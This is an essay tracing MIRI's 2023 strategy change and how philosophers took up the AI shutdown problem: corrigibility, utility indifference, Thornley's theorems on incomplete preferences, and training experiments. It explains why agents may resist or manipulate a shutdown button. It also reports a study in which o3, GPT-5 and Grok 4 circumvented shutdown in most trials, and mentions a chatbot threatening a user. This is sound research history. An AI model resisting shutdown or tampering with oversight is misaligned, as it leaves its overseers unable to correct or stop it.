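According to Bourgon, MIRI changed its strategy in 2023 because it had grown less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time and had found the public more receptive than it expected. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some of its staff more than they had anticipated. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until AI matched human abilities. MIRI's first aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was to explain the danger to a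 wide audience, and research came third.

This reversed one of the main assumptions behind the 2018 policy, that MIRI should leave persuasion to others. MIRI began to put far more time into writing up its views, and Yudkowsky's article for *Time* was the magazine's most viewed page for a week. One staff member disagreed with the new strategy and thought MIRI was still best at research. This person wanted more technical work, ideally with experiments, to convince scientific advisers, regulators and the AI companies, and hoped for something closer to an academic consensus about the risks.

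Readers of Bourgon's post also debated the old question of whether MIRI should publish in journals. One asked how MIRI could convince decision-makers with LessWrong posts instead of refereed articles. Another replied that newspapers take weeks and academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long, so anyone who wants to speak in real time has to use a forum. A third answered that MIRI had held these views for decades, so the delay could hardly be the problem. That seems right about the basic case for worrying about AI, which MIRI could have submitted to journals years earlier. It applies less to the policy proposals, which were new.

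MIRI still published little at first, even after it made communication a priority. A member of its communications team acknowledged that its public output in 2024 had been quite small, so secrecy was not the only reason for its short list of publications. That December, MIRI had just over two years of reserves and cancelled a planned fundraiser (MIRI, 2024), which delayed its having to account to donors for the years of private research.

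That moment came with the appeal of late 2025. The EA Forum commenter who asked MIRI about its past projects had noticed that other charities also switch between very different projects, and wanted to know what a donor could learn from MIRI's record about the next project's chances of success. Donors can at least read the books, articles and draft treaties from the new work, but they still have little evidence about the research of 2017 to 2020 except Soares's own verdict.

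## The shutdown problem: a MIRI question that philosophers took up

Philosophers could not use the research that MIRI kept private after 2018, but they did take up a question from an earlier MIRI paper about how to design a powerful AI that lets people switch it off. A workshop on AI and ethics had accepted the paper by October 2014, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2014), and met in Austin, Texas, the following January. By 2024 philosophers were writing about the problem in *Philosophical Studies*, one of their main journals.

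### Why an AI might resist

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with people trying to correct it. Such an AI would let its programmers change it or turn it off, and would not deceive them. It would repair a broken safety measure or at least report it, and any AI it built would have to behave the same way.

Nearly any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being shut down, because it will usually achieve more if it keeps running. Soares and his co-authors, who included Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong of FHI, rejected two easy remedies. One was to penalise deception. They expected a clever AI to look for tricks that the penalty didn't cover, and compared the remedy to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The other was to leave the AI unsure what it should aim at. Such an AI, if it had to maximise people's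 inner satisfaction, might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

So they studied a much smaller problem, an agent with a shutdown button. They hoped the example would make the general difficulty easier to understand, though they didn't expect anyone to attach such a button to a real machine.

### Utility indifference

Suppose an agent runs a factory and scores a point for every part it makes. It expects to make 100 parts if it keeps running. If someone presses the shutdown button, it scores 0 for shutting down and less than 0 for carrying on. It thinks there is an even chance that someone will press the button tonight, so if it leaves the button alone, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 points. If it spends ten parts' worth of time disabling the button, it expects 90, so it disables the button.

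The designers could offer points for shutting down, but a fixed reward can easily be too large. At 200 points, the agent would press the button itself, or do something alarming so that somebody else would press it.

Utility indifference replaces the fixed reward with one that keeps changing. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives its shutdown score plus a correction:

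f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a]

N is the ordinary score, S is the score for shutting down properly, and E is the average the agent expects. In the factory, f is 100 − 0 = 100. The agent now expects 100 points if it leaves the button alone, whether or not anyone presses it, and still gets 90 if it disables the button, so the agent has no reason to interfere. Once someone has pressed the button, the correction is a fixed number of points, and the agent does best by shutting down.

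Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will never give up anything just to change the chance that its shutdown button is pressed, but they also found two serious defects.

In their example of the first defect, the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5 points. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction makes a pressed button worth whatever the agent expects when the button stays unpressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so building the arm is worth 10 points. The agent therefore arranges its own shutdown after tails, as if that could make heads more likely. Soares and colleagues compared this to "managing the news", a fault that the philosopher David Lewis had found in evidential decision theory.

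The other defect appears when the agent builds something. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when someone presses the button. It won't do so if this causes even a tiny delay, because the correction would make up for any points it lost when the machines failed to stop. Economists call a similar problem moral hazard. A fully insured homeowner has no financial reason to start a fire or to buy a smoke alarm. The paper has only eight references, and none is about insurance or contracts. It identifies the defect without that literature, which might have revealed it sooner.

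They concluded that the problem was wide open. They wrote that a solution might require giving up on agents that maximise utility, but they didn't know what should replace such agents.

### Who had asked before

People worried about whether they could switch off machines long before MIRI existed. Alan Turing mentioned turning off the power in a 1951 radio talk, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about machines that people could not interfere with once they were running. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that most goals would lead an AI to protect itself. These were mainly warnings, and none included a design for an agent that would not resist being switched off.

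Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, did propose one. He imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI at the first sign of trouble. A clever AI would try to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the explosion depend on a random event, such as a quantum measurement, and adjusting the AI's utility function so that both results of the event had equal utility. The designers would not need to understand the AI's other goals. He warned that the adjustment might not survive if the AI rewrote itself.

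So the main idea came from inside a philosophy faculty, and the MIRI researchers credited him. Their joint paper added a list of conditions that any solution must meet and proofs of where his idea fell short. (Armstrong had a version that avoided the machinery defect, but agents using it would act on false beliefs and take bad bets.)

Computer scientists soon took up the problem. According to MIRI, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau presented a paper at a leading AI conference in June 2016 on agents that people can safely interrupt. Around the same time, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley revived the idea of an AI that is unsure what people want, and argued that such an AI would treat an attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was making a mistake. *Human Control* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, used causal diagrams and counted a system as shut down only if everything it had created to act on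 its behalf had also stopped. Academic philosophers, apart from those at FHI, had hardly worked on the problem.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, first wrote up his results for an essay contest. He won the largest prize, $16,000, according to *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*. Soares, a judge, called the entry "a great start".

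In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) considers how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He credits the problem to Soares and colleagues, whose theorems covered agents that maximise expected utility. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and show when an agent with an incentive to interfere with the button will act on it. But he requires less of the agent than MIRI did, since it needn't repair the button or ensure that any successors it builds are obedient.

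Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent could lower this to 10% or raise it to 90%. Thornley proves that an agent that would rather keep running will lower the chance, and one that would rather shut down will raise it. His proof makes six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preferences between two options don't depend on what else is on offer.
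- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It wants a higher chance of the result it prefers.
- Swapping equally good prizes in a gamble makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the results.

This theorem would not apply to an agent with no preference about the button, but Thornley argues that a useful agent will usually have one. For example, an agent might discover between zero and five facts, in either a short run or a long one, and prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If its preferences are complete, then for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. If it values three facts in a short run exactly as much as two in a long run, it must prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Each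 short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent will have a preference in at least 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long one.

The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent its shutdown. Suppose an agent would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and gains nothing from an idle day before it shuts down. Thornley shows that it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown tomorrow. Less patient agents would sacrifice less, but impatient agents are not very useful.

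An agent that is certain to leave the button alone must break at least one of the assumptions, so Thornley examines each one. Utility indifference, for example, makes an agent's preferences depend on which other options are available. Engineers might also train an agent to dislike tampering, but it could still make threats, hide its behaviour or build a decoy button, and they could not be sure the training had covered every such tactic. He finds no assumption that an agent could clearly break while remaining both safe and useful.

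Academic decision theorists often work like this, stating separate conditions on preferences and proving what follows from each combination. Thornley borrows some of the steps from the economist Amartya Sen. But he uses these methods for an unusual purpose, to study how we want artificial agents to behave rather than what would be rational for them. He calls this constructive decision theory.

Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 in the same contest for a proof about indifference. He considered two reasonable-sounding rules. If two actions carry the same chance of shutdown, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. And if one action gives a better score both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't, the agent should prefer that one. These four actions illustrate the problem:

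| Action | Chance of shutdown | Score if shut down | Score if not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 10% | 4 | 1 | 1.3 |
| C | 90% | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |
| D | 90% | 1 | 11 | 2 |

A has a higher expected score than B, and C has a higher expected score than D. But B beats C, and D beats A, whether or not shutdown happens. The agent therefore prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. Any solution has to give up one of the rules, so MIRI's trouble with the coin was not just the result of a mistake in one formula.

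### Incomplete preferences

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. This person may prefer neither, even if the law firm adds $1,000 to its offer. If the two careers had been exactly equal in value, the extra money would have made the person prefer law. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and philosophers had been studying such cases for decades.

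Thornley wanted agents to have a gap between any two runs that end at different times. The fact-finding agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of the same length, but would have no preference between four facts in a short run and five in a long one. It would then have no preference that could lead it to tamper with the button. It might still tamper at random, so Thornley added rules for comparing gambles, and argued that an agent following them would neither resist shutdown nor seek it. His proposal was a specific answer to the question MIRI had left open in 2015 about what could replace utility maximisation.

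He admitted that it might be hard to train an agent not to manage the news, which was the fault in MIRI's coin example. The agent might also lose the gaps in its preferences as it became more capable. Many LessWrong writers believed that an agent with preferences like these could be led step by step into a bad deal, and would therefore tend to become a utility maximiser. For example, it might swap five facts in a short run for four in a long one, then swap those for four in a short run, ending with one fact fewer than it started with.

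Thornley challenged this belief in *There are No Coherence Theorems*, a February 2023 draft that appears in the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. An agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences if it refuses any option worse than one it has already turned down. This is a good reply to the claim that gaps must lead to losses, but it doesn't show that the gaps would survive further training.

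The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson made a rival proposal in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024). They suggested building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. If one became dangerously capable, it would use its new abilities to shut itself down, which would alert its makers. Soares and colleagues had feared that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this problem. Thornley's approach also found support outside philosophy, in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which treats the shutdown problem as a game in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it doesn't fully know.

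### Tests and objections

Thornley and several co-authors went on to train agents to have these gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes the latest experiments, by Carissa Cullen and colleagues. Their agents move around a small simulated grid, collecting coins, and can press a button that postpones the end of the game. The researchers measured how evenly each agent divided its choices between the possible lengths l:

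Neutrality = −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two possible lengths, an agent that chooses each half the time scores 1, one that chooses the same length 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and one that always chooses the same length scores 0. A second measure, usefulness, compared the coins an agent collected with the most it could have expected to collect in a game of that length. The agents came close to the maximum on both. The games were tiny, so this is only weak evidence that the training would work on a large language model.

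Thorstad, the philosopher who had defended peer review against the forums, objected that such agents carry a high "safety tax". Suppose a short game yields one coin and a long one yields ten. An ordinary agent always postpones the end and gets ten. A neutral agent does so only half the time and averages 5.5, yet its usefulness score is perfect. The loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues acknowledged that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Some of this loss is deliberate, since MIRI worried about agents that delay shutdown to get more done. But Thorstad's objection is strong for the many tasks in which the owner would be happy for the agent to carry on.

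Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorems support fears of a catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI that wanted to keep running might stop when asked, because the request is a sign of danger and because the AI cares what people want. Thorstad thinks people who expect it to ignore an urgent warning need to argue for that separately. This is a fair criticism of inferring extinction from the theorems, but his argument is less reassuring if the AI has learned the wrong idea of what people want, as in MIRI's example of the opiates.

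The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting entirely if the instructions explained how to comply. The task involved no serious harm, so the study shows little about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

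### How philosophers came to the problem

The question suited philosophers. It can be stated briefly in terms of preferences and utility, which decision theorists already knew. Functional decision theory had those advantages too and still had a hard time with referees, but with it Yudkowsky and Soares were asking philosophers to accept a new account of rational choice. Philosophers could work on the shutdown problem without agreeing with MIRI about Newcomb's problem. MIRI had also left the shutdown problem unsolved, so a partial result was worth publishing.

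Thornley's training also mattered. MIRI had a rough idea that utility maximisation might have to be abandoned. Thornley knew how to divide utility maximisation into separate assumptions, and which of them philosophers had already managed without. His employer, the Global Priorities Institute, also suited the work. In *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, it asked for research on how AI might cause a catastrophe, and was equally interested in careful arguments that AI wouldn't.

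Money helped bring philosophers in. Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 for the shutdown contest, which ran alongside one on AIs that learn the wrong goals. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* offered prizes of up to $100,000 and was aimed mainly at people new to alignment research. The deadline was extended to 1 May 2023, and the two contests drew 118 entries. Some commenters thought the judges came from too small a circle and would put off established machine learning researchers. Another commenter, who had worked on corrigibility, thought published proofs had already mostly solved the technical problem and that bloggers ignored the proofs.

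The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, ran a larger programme. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered $60,000 grants to philosophy doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The Center's *AISN #28* (2023) reports that a dozen philosophers took part for seven months and wrote 21 papers. The fellowship's output included drafts by Thornley and Goldstein. A grant of $1,433,000 in February 2023 paid for the programme, a workshop and some competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. *Retrospective* describes a separate fellowship, PIBBSS, which paired researchers from several fields with alignment mentors for three months that summer.

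The philosophers also needed somewhere to publish, and *Philosophical Studies* planned a special issue on AI safety. Submissions were due by 1 November 2023, and the journal received more than 30 papers. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, edited the issue.

Public interest in AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The organisers had announced the contest at least a week before the release and were also planning the fellowship that year, so this interest can't explain why the programmes began. But it probably made philosophers keener to join. Thornley could cite an example that wasn't available in 2015, a chatbot that had threatened to "ruin" a user.

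Academic philosophers came to the problem partly through the contest and the fellowship. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, which had paid for much of MIRI's research, funded both programmes, and Thornley's paper lists both programmes among its funders. Philosophers' interest is therefore weaker evidence that the question is important than if they had found it unprompted. The funding doesn't undermine the proofs, which anyone can check, and two anonymous referees read Thornley's paper for the journal.

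Work on the shutdown problem now draws on both communities. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list corrigibility among the areas of AI safety where philosophers can contribute most. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which offers a way to turn any record of an AI agent's actions into a shutdown test, cites the 2015 workshop paper and three papers by Thornley.
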